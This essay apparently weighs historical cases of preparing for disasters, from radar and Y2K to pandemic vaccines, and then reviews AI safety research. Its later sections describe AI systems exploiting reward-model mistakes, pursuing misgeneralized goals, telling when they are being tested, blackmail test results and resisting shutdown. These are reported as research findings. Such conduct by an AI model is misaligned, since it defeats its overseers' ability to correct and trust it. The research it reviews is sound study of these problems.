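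Baldwin also doubted that bans on bombing would work, because he expected countries to break any such promise under the stress of war. "We have never known mankind to go back on a new invention," he added, which is close to the modern argument that AI is inevitable. Yet he did not think preparation was pointless, and said in the same speech that a government which neglected its air-raid precautions would be guilty of "criminal negligence". Politicians quoted his phrase for years and drew opposite conclusions from it. Airminded's *It’s that quote again* (2019) describes a later debate in which the Labour opposition took it as proof that air armaments were futile, while Baldwin used it to argue that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals.

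He was probably right about 1932. According to an introduction to *The Air Threat*, a later reprint of the speech, no effective defence yet existed. The evidence from exercises is mixed. According to the history group Purbeck Radar, well over half the bombers in a 1934 exercise reached their targets unopposed, even though the defenders knew their routes in advance. The Evening Star's *Royal Air Force* (July 1934) reported that fighters had intercepted 29 of 40 raiding squadrons on one night, but added that a real enemy would have chosen misty weather.

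Radar undermined Baldwin's premise. In February 1935 British scientists showed that an aircraft reflects enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect it. Defenders could now locate bombers and send fighters to meet them, instead of having to search the sky. Doing this required a system for sharing and acting on the information. Coastal radar stations telephoned their readings to a central room, where staff combined conflicting reports into a single track for each raid. They passed the tracks to regional headquarters, which chose the squadrons, and local controllers then guided the pilots by radio. Inland, where the radar did not reach, volunteers with binoculars tracked the aircraft. The Royal Air Force spent four years building and rehearsing this system. Before the war it had considered an interception rate of 30% to 50% excellent, and in the summer of 1940 the average was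 around 90%.

Hugh Dowding, who commanded the fighters, says in his official account, *The Battle of Britain* (1946), that no other means could have provided the warnings that radar gave. He also reports that the main radar stations could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet, and that he began the war with the equivalent of 34 squadrons, against an official requirement of 52. In February 1940 he asked for airfields and warning systems to cover the south and west of England. He received approval in May, so the defences there were "very incomplete" when the Germans attacked from their new bases in France.

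Comparing day and night raids gives a partial indication of what radar achieved in the battle, though we can't observe how Britain would have fared without it. By day the system was ready and Baldwin's claim proved false, because losses forced the Germans to give up large daylight bomber raids. At night the volunteers could follow raiders only by sound, which Dowding says was not accurate enough for interception. Some fighters had their own radar, but an official despatch in The London Gazette (1948) records that in November 1940 there were only six squadrons of them, in aircraft that were too slow. Because the night defences were unfinished, night bombers usually did get through in the winter of 1940, as Baldwin had said they always would.

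*Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* (Fagan, Horwood and colleagues, 2020) estimates how the battle might have gone otherwise. It builds thousands of alternative campaigns by drawing at random from the actual days of fighting, making some kinds of day more or less likely. In the alternative that favoured Germany most, the attack began earlier and concentrated on airfields. According to a University of York summary, these changes would have cut Britain's chance of winning from 50% to under 10%, or from 98% to 34%, depending on what its real chance was. The method doesn't simulate the battle without radar, so it can't measure how much radar helped. But it suggests that the outcome depended on a few weeks and a few decisions, which makes it hard to believe that four years of preparation made no difference.

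### Ready for the dead and not for the homeless

Preparation on the ground had a more mixed record, because planners relied on forecasts that turned out badly wrong. Richard Titmuss, who wrote the official history of Britain's wartime social services, traces these forecasts in the chapter *The Expected Consequences*. In 1924 the Air Staff used a handful of German raids in 1917–18 to estimate 50 casualties per ton of bombs. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from, but they kept multiplying it by ever larger estimates of German bomb tonnage. Another chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, compares the forecasts with what happened.

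| | Forecast before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first two weeks | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Dead and injured per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | About 222,000 in the whole war |

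The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, and it sent local authorities a million burial forms. Psychiatrists expected mental casualties to outnumber physical ones by three to one. Officials discussed using 17,000 soldiers to control panic in London, but the panic did not occur.

Titmuss lists protective measures such as shelters and evacuation as only one possible reason why the death toll was lower than predicted, along with poor research and an exaggerated idea of German strength. The evidence for evacuation in particular is stronger, because the casualty rate in London fell steeply even a few miles from the centre.

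Meanwhile, the planners overlooked the homelessness that bombing would cause. For every civilian killed in the large cities, bombing drove 35 people out of their homes, and about 2.25 million people had become homeless by June 1941. Titmuss says the size of the problem surprised the authorities, although the data to foresee it existed before the war. A ton of bombs did more damage to houses and less harm to people than anyone had planned for.

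### Shelters against nuclear weapons

After 1945 people made Baldwin's claim about nuclear weapons, with better reason. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that told households how to build an indoor refuge from doors and bags of earth. The historian E. P. Thompson answered with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*, and many people thought the official advice was absurd.

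Whether it was absurd to tell people to take cover from a nuclear attack depended on where they lived and what kind of attack came. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated what a one-megaton bomb exploding at ground level would do to Detroit. It assumed that 98% of people within 1.7 miles would die, and no household precaution would change that. Between 2.7 and 4.7 miles away, it assumed that 5% would die and 45% would be injured, many by flying glass and debris, so lying down behind something solid is sensible advice for people at that distance.

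Shelter helps most farther from the explosion, where it protects people from fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts downwind. Fallout's radiation weakens roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. If the outdoor dose rate is 500 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) per hour one hour after the explosion, a person who stays outside will receive about 1,700 rads over the next two weeks. A dose of about 450 rads is enough to kill half the people exposed to it. American planners required public fallout shelters to reduce exposure at least fortyfold, which would cut the two-week dose to about 43 rads, too little to cause radiation sickness.

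Shelters could have saved many people after an attack on missile silos in thinly populated areas. Estimates of the deaths from such an attack on the United States ranged from about 2 million to 20 million, partly because of different assumptions about shelter. The claim that shelters were futile was much stronger for an all-out attack on cities. Shelters might have kept many people alive for a month after such an attack, but the survivors would have come out to a country without hospitals, fuel or much food, and smoke from burning cities might have ruined harvests around the world. In 1983 the British Medical Association concluded that Britain's health service could not cope with the casualties from even one megaton weapon.

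Critics also argued that shelters would make politicians more willing to risk a war. If they were right, the added risk could outweigh the lives that shelters would save. There has been no nuclear attack since 1945 to test either side's claims, so all these figures come from models and from studies of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and weapons tests.

### The millennium bug

The Y2K or millennium bug is the favourite example of people who think preparation is wasteful. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. In the late 1990s consultants and officials warned that this would disrupt payrolls, power stations and air traffic in 2000. Organisations checked millions of lines of code and replaced much of their equipment. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, cites estimates that this work cost A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion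 worldwide.

The Y2K bug caused very little trouble. The most serious failure reported from Australia and New Zealand in the first hour of 2000 was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. Some failures elsewhere were worse. A US ground station couldn't process pictures from spy satellites for several hours, and a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. According to TIME, public relief soon turned to derision, and people called the whole thing a hoax.

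John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger before 2000, compares places that prepared for the Y2K bug with places that did not. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head thought that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no significant trouble, and neither did most small firms and schools that had done nothing, including many of the 23 million small businesses in the United States that had worried the government. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have fixed problems as they appeared and kept thorough checking for the few systems that could not be allowed to stop.

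Defenders of the spending have several replies, and he discusses most of them:

- Less prepared countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with the oldest systems should have suffered most.
- Those countries benefited from repairs that others had paid for. Italian firms did use international software that its makers had already corrected. Quiggin answers that officials had said the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, which somebody had to check one by one. He also asks why Australia didn't wait for others' repairs too.
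- Small firms did have failures but mended them quietly. The US government's own report said this, noting that over 70% of companies had met Y2K faults before the new year without the public noticing. Quiggin takes it as proof that repairing faults afterwards worked.

The second reply is stronger than he allows. If American and British work corrected the software that everyone used, Italy shows only that a country could safely do little while others did a lot, not that every country could have done little. This reasoning supports the early repair of shared software and large financial systems, but not the later campaign to check lifts, fax machines and vending machines.

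Quiggin also argues that people could have recognised before 2000 that the threat was exaggerated. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their computers already had to handle the new date. One consulting firm had estimated that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, so by that estimate none would fail in 2000 either. Some organisations that had prepared badly also got through 1999 without a critical failure, which weakens the objection that repairs had prevented failures that year.

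In his view, the money was wasted because managers feared blame. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little if all went well and might be sued if anything failed, while one who overspent could always say the spending had worked. The preparedness paradox made that excuse impossible to disprove. Fear of lawsuits also helps explain why the panic was mostly confined to English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily.

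### Did prepared countries do better against COVID-19?

Few disasters have had more warning than the COVID-19 pandemic. Harford (2020), in *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*, lists warnings including a 2015 talk by Bill Gates that 2.5 million people had watched by the end of 2019, and an official report in October 2019 that described a "cycle of panic and neglect". The same month, a group of research organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their laboratories, plans, hospitals and laws, and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second.

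Both then had very high death tolls. Abbey and colleagues reported in 2020 that the index did not predict how well rich countries responded, and Aitken and colleagues wrote in a letter the same year that it predicted the burden of disease "in the opposite direction". If so, spending on preparation seemed to do harm. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* is one of several later attempts to explain the pattern.

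Part of the explanation is that many countries did not count all their dead. Researchers can get round this by estimating excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* puts them at 18.2 million worldwide by the end of 2021, about three times the 5.94 million deaths that countries had reported. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* gives India 4.74 million excess deaths, roughly ten times its official count, and the United States 932,000, not far above its own. The United States and Brazil look exceptionally bad on reported deaths, but *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* shows that Russia, Mexico and many other countries had more excess deaths per person. A country with good laboratories scores well for preparation, but it also finds more of its cases,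 so its reported figures look worse.

The other correction is for age, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people and the countries with high scores tend to have old populations. An example with invented numbers shows how much the two corrections can matter. Two countries each have 10 million people, and with a typical response the disease kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else.

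| | Prepared country (20% over 65) | Unprepared country (5% over 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 17,000 | 5,000 |
| Excess deaths | 18,000 | 14,600 |
| Deaths expected from its age structure | 24,000 | 9,750 |
| Excess deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The prepared country reports more than three times as many deaths, but it did twice as well after adjusting for age.

Ledesma and colleagues made both corrections for real countries in a 2023 paper, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected from its age structure, and allowed for differences in income. Countries with higher scores then had lower death rates, which reverses the early finding. But this result appeared only with excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation,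 an American research centre, and not with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Better-prepared countries may also differ from others in ways that income doesn't capture.

The correction removes the evidence that preparation was useless, but it doesn't prove that preparation helped much. The index measured what a country had available, not whether its leaders would use it. New Zealand ranked only 35th, but it closed its borders early and had fewer deaths than in normal years. It had the advantage of being a remote island, but other remote island countries let the virus in.

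### Research that was ready before the virus

The best case for early work on pandemics comes from laboratory research. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. The most useful antibodies recognise the first shape, but a spike made for a vaccine tends to change into the second. In 2017 Pallesen, Wang and colleagues published a way to hold the spike in its first shape by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, which is stiffer. The altered spike produced a stronger immune response in mice.

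Research on MERS helped vaccine designers respond to COVID-19, because the spikes of related viruses are alike. MERS had killed fewer than a thousand people, and a critic in 2017 could have argued that the work would be wasted if MERS faded away, and would be about the wrong disease if some other virus caused the next pandemic. Another virus did cause it. When Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, vaccine designers made the same two changes to its spike that researchers had made to the MERS spike. Moderna's vaccine reached its first volunteer on 16 March, about nine weeks later. The Pfizer-BioNTech, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax vaccines used the same two changes.

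Comparing vaccines suggests what each piece of earlier research contributed. AstraZeneca's vaccine used the natural spike and still worked, though less well in trials than Moderna's, which used the altered spike, so the alteration was helpful but not essential. CureVac's vaccine also used the altered spike but lacked a chemical change to its RNA that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had described in 2005, and it was only 48% effective. These comparisons are rough because the vaccines differed in other ways, and CureVac's had a low dose and was tested while newer variants were circulating.

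Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year, or over 1.6 million a month. At that rate, research that made the vaccines available even a few weeks sooner was worth far more than it cost.

### The epidemic that never came

Preparing for a pandemic can also be an expensive mistake. In early 1976 a new swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The virus appeared to resemble the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided about $135 million. Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people. The government stopped the programme in December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that can be fatal. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people who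 received it, and the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix.

Most Americans were never vaccinated and they did not catch swine flu either, so the preparedness paradox is no defence of the programme. But acting on a false alarm isn't necessarily a bad decision. Suppose there had been a 2% chance of a pandemic like that of 1957, which killed about 116,000 Americans, and that vaccination would have halved the deaths. The programme would then have saved 1,160 lives on average, at about $116,000 each. That would have been a reasonable price even after allowing for the harm from the vaccine.

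Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme for the government in 1978, faulted officials for treating making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. Officials had to start production in the spring because it takes months, but they could have stored the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. They argued that influenza spreads faster than a country can vaccinate, which is a real objection to waiting. But by October there had been no sign of the virus for months, and they had set no point at which they would reconsider.

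### Who gets credit for preparation

Evidence on natural disasters in the United States suggests that government prepares too little for them, although the swine flu programme and the Y2K campaign might suggest that governments prepare too much. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined election results with records of disasters and government spending. They estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. They also found that voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, which gives presidents an electoral incentive to favour relief.

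The $15 figure is an estimate from past spending, so the next dollar might achieve less, especially if governments fund the best projects first. Even at a third of that return, the country would be spending too little. The estimate also applies to dangers that recur in known places, where engineers know which levees to strengthen.

The politicians in Healy and Malhotra's work and the managers in Quiggin's faced opposite incentives. A manager who ignored the Y2K bug risked a lawsuit over a fault that everybody had heard of and could understand, whereas a president who neglects a levee will probably be out of office by the time it breaks. So there is no general tendency to prepare too much or too little. For AI, it matters whether the people in charge expect to be blamed for a failure. Reporting rules and liability laws can change that expectation, though the Y2K campaign showed that liability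 can also produce a lot of useless checking.

### How far these cases apply to AI

The people preparing in these cases mostly understood the danger. The Air Staff had the records of earlier raids, programmers knew what a two-digit date was, and virologists had already studied two deadly coronaviruses. Even so, British planners forecast ten times too many deaths and overlooked the people bombing would make homeless. Forecasts about AI are likely to be worse, because nobody has seen a superintelligence.

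This is a much stronger reason to be wary of detailed plans than to do nothing. The burial forms were useful only if one forecast was right. Radar would have helped against almost any daytime attack, whether it came in 1938 or 1940, and the spike research helped against a virus nobody had yet seen. The closest equivalents of radar and the spike research for AI are ways to detect misbehaviour, reliable reporting of incidents, and trained people who can change their plans.

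Y2K supports fixing problems as they appear, but only where failures are small, separate and easy to repair. A faulty payroll program does not hide its fault or copy itself to another company. Opponents in a war adapt. For example, the German air force moved its attacks to the night, when radar was least useful. An AI system that can tell when people are testing it could make a defence obsolete in a similar way. However, many present AI faults are more like the payroll fault, and Quiggin's advice is good for those.

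Researchers may also be unable to judge preparation for advanced AI by comparing countries. Italy could ignore the millennium bug without endangering Australia, and economists could compare the two afterwards. If one careless developer loses control of a superintelligence, careful countries will suffer too, and nobody may survive to compare the results.

None of these cases shows what people can do about a danger from a technology that nobody has built yet. Closer precedents are Leo Szilard's efforts in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret and the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering.

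## Early work on technologies that did not yet exist

One reason to doubt that people can prepare for advanced AI is that hardly anyone seems to have done anything similar before. Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell told Katja Grace which features of AI safety work made it look unpromising to him. To find out whether efforts with those features ever succeed, she then wrote two case studies for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one on the physicist Leo Szilard and one on a 1975 conference on genetic engineering. The table draws on AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) for Szilard and on Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) for the conference.

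| Feature | Szilard's secret patent | Asilomar conference |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was new | Yes | Partly |
| Leading scientists were unconcerned | Yes | No |
| The prediction was complicated | Yes | Yes |
| The precautions had few other uses | Mostly | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety |
| There was little chance to learn by trial and error | Yes | Yes |
| Work began 15 years or more ahead | Nearly (11 years) | No |

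These features described AI safety work fairly well in 2015. Some no longer apply, because researchers can now study capable systems and many leading scientists are worried.

### Szilard's attempts to keep a secret

In 1933 Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled from the Nazis to England, thought of a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron striking a nucleus made it emit two more, those two could strike other nuclei and release four, and so on in a chain reaction. He patented the idea in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, and in 1936 the British Admiralty agreed to keep the patent secret. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), some of its science was wrong. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's case study, says it is unclear whether Szilard wanted to hide the technology or to interest the military in it, and that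 the patent did neither.

In 1935 Leo Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, reports that Britain's leading physicists received the proposal coolly. They thought a nuclear chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. He complained that action would seem to many people "premature to take" until it was too late.

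At the end of 1938 scientists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and Szilard, now in New York, revived his plan. The physicist Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions. In March 1939 Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publishing their group's results, and physicists in Britain and Washington promised to cooperate.

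Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold their results. They thought a bomb was many years away, and a mistaken press report suggested that Americans had already published the main result. They also believed that nuclear laboratories everywhere were working on the question, so someone else would publish if they did not. In fact, only Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia University was doing a similar experiment. The team's belief that publication was inevitable helped bring it about, and when the French results appeared in April, they led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

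Szilard kept pressing for secrecy, and in 1940 he succeeded. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. After Szilard objected to publication, a senior colleague asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy hydrogen, of which they never had enough. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed to plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb. By that summer Gregory Breit, who had learned about the problem in long conversations with Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner, had arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee withheld the sensitive ones, and the government took no part.

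MIRI's summary concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project on average, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. The secrecy also misled British scientists, who never saw the carbon measurement and, like the Germans, thought carbon an unlikely choice.

Szilard advocated restraint, but in 1939 he and Albert Einstein also warned President Roosevelt that atomic weapons were feasible and urged the United States to pursue them. Because he feared a German bomb, Szilard later helped build the American one as chief physicist at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Even here his influence is uncertain, because the committee that Roosevelt set up in response to the warning does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

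Szilard's early work was useful mostly as preparation. He could act quickly in 1939 because he had spent five years on a question that no other physicist was concentrating on, and his plan was largely the one he had drawn up in 1935. The patent achieved nothing, and the measures that had an effect came only about five years before the bomb.

### The Asilomar conference

In 1972 Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford University combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the combined DNA into live bacteria next, but Berg put the experiment on hold after another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised the alarm. A year later Herbert Boyer described a technique that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a halt to certain experiments, and scientists everywhere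 seem to have complied, even those who disagreed.

The halt lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety guidelines. These required stricter precautions for riskier experiments and temporarily ruled out a few. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, made the guidelines a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

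The scientists therefore did what they set out to do, but the dangers they feared appear to have been "close to non-existent", as Grace puts it. The main lasting benefit was unintended. Researchers from other fields had rushed into genetics without learning how to handle microbes, and the guidelines made them learn.

Grace also doubts that the precautions would have been enough against a severe danger. Suppose a harmful organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. The procedures would prevent half the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month.

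Asilomar is weak evidence for preparing years in advance, because the risks were "overwhelmingly immediate". David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away and that he knew of nobody who had predicted the new technique. The case fits dealing with problems when they appear at least as well as it fits starting early.

But waiting worked partly because the field was small and few companies were involved. Berg thinks scientists worried about their research should find common ground with the public before commercial interests arrive. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that stronger competition would make a similar agreement harder today. If they are right, the best time to agree on limits may be before a technology is valuable, when its dangers are still hard to see.

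The conference also shows that an institution can outlast one of its assumptions. The guidelines and the committee that oversaw them lasted for decades, and the guidelines became less strict as evidence of safety accumulated. But the guidelines were based on the assumption that safety meant keeping engineered organisms in a laboratory. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* points out that this assumption doesn't suit genetically modified crops and other organisms meant for release.

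### Learning from human preferences

AI safety research now has a record of its own, because people began it long before capable language models existed. Its clearest practical success came in June 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. Their method has four steps:

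1. The system tries out actions in a video game or a simulated robot body.
2. People watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the one they prefer.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each moment a score.
4. The system trains to earn high scores, while people go on comparing new clips.

If the scores in two clips add up to *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

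e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

A clip with a score of 2 should therefore beat one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. If people often choose the other clip, training adjusts the scores.

The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its surroundings. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour of people's time. Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep giving feedback during training, because otherwise the system could exploit mistakes in the reward model, a problem developers still struggle with.

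"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", published in June 2017, said that if people could communicate their real objectives to AI systems, it would be a significant step towards addressing concerns about misalignment, for which it cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and other work. Its experiments involved no language models, and researchers at Google published the network design behind today's models that same month. OpenAI later adapted the paper's method to language and used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in 2022. The method still worked because it assumes only that a system can learn from a reward and that people can compare its results.

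It is less clear how much credit safety researchers deserve. Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, and say their method follows the same basic approach as two predecessors. Their main contribution was to make that approach work with modern neural networks and harder tasks. Someone else would probably have done this eventually. But Christiano recalls that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human feedback was too expensive to be practical, which suggests that the work might have taken a few more years without his team.

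### A failure that theorists described first

Early researchers also described some failures before anyone had seen them in a trained system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) starts from the fact that training selects a system for its behaviour, whatever goal lies behind it. If two goals lead to the same behaviour during training, the system may learn either one. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that has learned to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It does well in training because sweeping makes floors clean. Once in use, it scatters the dust again so that it can keep sweeping.

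Two years later, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained an agent on a video game in which it had to avoid obstacles and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but usually ignored it and ran to the end.

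Another experiment used an idea from Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper. An agent trained in mazes where cheese was always in the top right corner kept heading for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In a third experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour more than the shape.

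In the coin experiment, randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. That is encouraging for developers who know which feature to vary, but this remedy is harder to apply when nobody has noticed that two goals coincide.

The experiments confirmed the general prediction but not every part of the theory. The 2019 paper was mainly about systems that search internally for ways to achieve a goal. Langosco and colleagues inferred their agents' goals from behaviour and did not show that the agents performed any such search. They also designed the games so that the right goal and the wrong one would coincide in training.

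Researchers have since extended the idea to language models. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that it matters whether a system lacks ability or has the wrong goal, because a system that plans towards the wrong goal can behave worse as it understands the world better. The paper reports a conjecture that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, answered questions about how to commit crimes because it had learned the wrong goal, even though its reward was correct.

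*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) raises a concern about agents that carry out long tasks. Human feedback may reward work that looks correct over work that is correct, and a small difference between the two goals can affect many later actions before anyone notices. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes further and calls the game experiments the most direct evidence that AI systems form goals spontaneously. The agents in those experiments ran to the right, which is limited support for such a broad claim.

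The blackmail results of Kutasov and colleagues follow a similar pattern, since training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test had improved its behaviour mostly on the test itself. The early theory offers a natural explanation, but it is harder to show that the theory helped anyone find a better kind of training, because engineers who had never read it might also have tried more varied examples. Theorists have also made many predictions, and people remember the successful ones best.

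William MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he attended seminars for *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, found them frustrating and "pie-in-the-sky", and expected them to have little effect. He now says he was wrong, because the ideas have become enormously influential and most people don't realise where they came from. MacAskill is well placed to judge how far the ideas spread, and his earlier doubts make his account somewhat more credible. But he was talking about their influence on conversation, which doesn't establish that they made AI safer.

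### Mathematics that found little use

MIRI put much of its early effort into a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason. Its best-known result, from 2016, is a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The procedure treats probabilities as prices in a market and guarantees that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited amount. It is far too slow for practical use, and it has had little influence on language models, whose developers train networks on text instead of programming in rules of reasoning.

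In an earlier project, MIRI researchers looked for a formula that would make an AI agent accept being switched off without trying to bring it about. They found no satisfactory answer. But their term for this willingness to accept correction, corrigibility, became standard, and Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal for building it into general-purpose models.

MIRI itself lost confidence in its research. In 2020 it announced that a newer line of work, which it had kept largely private, had mostly failed. In 2024 it shifted its main effort to persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI's loss of confidence is stronger evidence against the research than an outsider's criticism would be, because an organisation has an incentive to defend its past work. But it doesn't prove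 that theory is useless, since MIRI concluded that there was too little time, and a theory that fails to help with today's systems could still help with later ones.

Practical research can also come too early. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Christiano says that most methods meant to build on his 2017 work did not do well on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. One was debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer. He had expected such methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. He considers this the best argument that the work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for larger models.

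### Whether early warnings made things worse

A more serious charge is that people who worried about AI helped start the race they feared. In 2010 DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference organised by what is now MIRI. OpenAI's founders presented it in 2015 as a safer alternative to leaving AI to others, and former OpenAI employees with similar concerns founded Anthropic in 2021. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence, by interesting people in the subject, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

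The two activities overlapped closely, and training people to think about advanced AI does not determine how they will use that training. The 2017 paper on human preferences was co-written by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and by Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who went on to co-found Anthropic. Matthew Barnett, who in 2019 suggested one of the experiments that Langosco and colleagues carried out, later co-founded Mechanize to automate the economy.

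Defenders reply that advanced AI was coming anyway. Google invented the network design behind language models without any special concern about misalignment, and faster chips would have led somebody to build large models. They can add that safety-minded companies sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But a race with more competitors is harder to slow down, even if each one is more careful than the company it displaced. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the warnings, so their overall effect is very uncertain. The effect of Szilard's letter to Roosevelt is hard to judge for the same reason, though on a smaller scale.

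Both sides of the dispute over human feedback have given numbers. A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because human feedback had made it a usable product. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which had apparently been trained more conventionally and behaved so badly that it seemed commercially unviable.

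Christiano answered that ordinary training on good conversations would have produced a similar product. He argued that people had underestimated language models and would have discovered their abilities by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks. The critic thought that ChatGPT had brought the date forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and also worried about drawing Google and Microsoft into a race. Gould and Bostock expect a delay close to 16 weeks from a 60-day waiting period for every new model.

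If others would soon have developed the method anyway, developing it early did less good as well as less harm, as with replaceable workers. Christiano thinks the stronger case for harm is that people with safety concerns helped to train large language models in the first place.

Opponents of preparation cannot consistently argue both that early work changes nothing and that early warnings helped to create the leading AI companies. If the warnings did help, then early work can have enormous effects, and the history would be a reason to take more care in choosing projects, especially when a project would make AI more useful or attract new competitors.

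### What lasted

Concepts and people lasted best in these cases. The idea that a system can learn the wrong goal outlasted the game-playing agents that first demonstrated it, and Hubinger now works on alignment at Anthropic. Institutions can last too. METR began in 2022 as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and assessed Anthropic's progress in 2026. Work that depended on detailed guesses about the technology fared worse, such as Szilard's first mechanisms for a chain reaction and safety rules for organisms that would never leave the laboratory.

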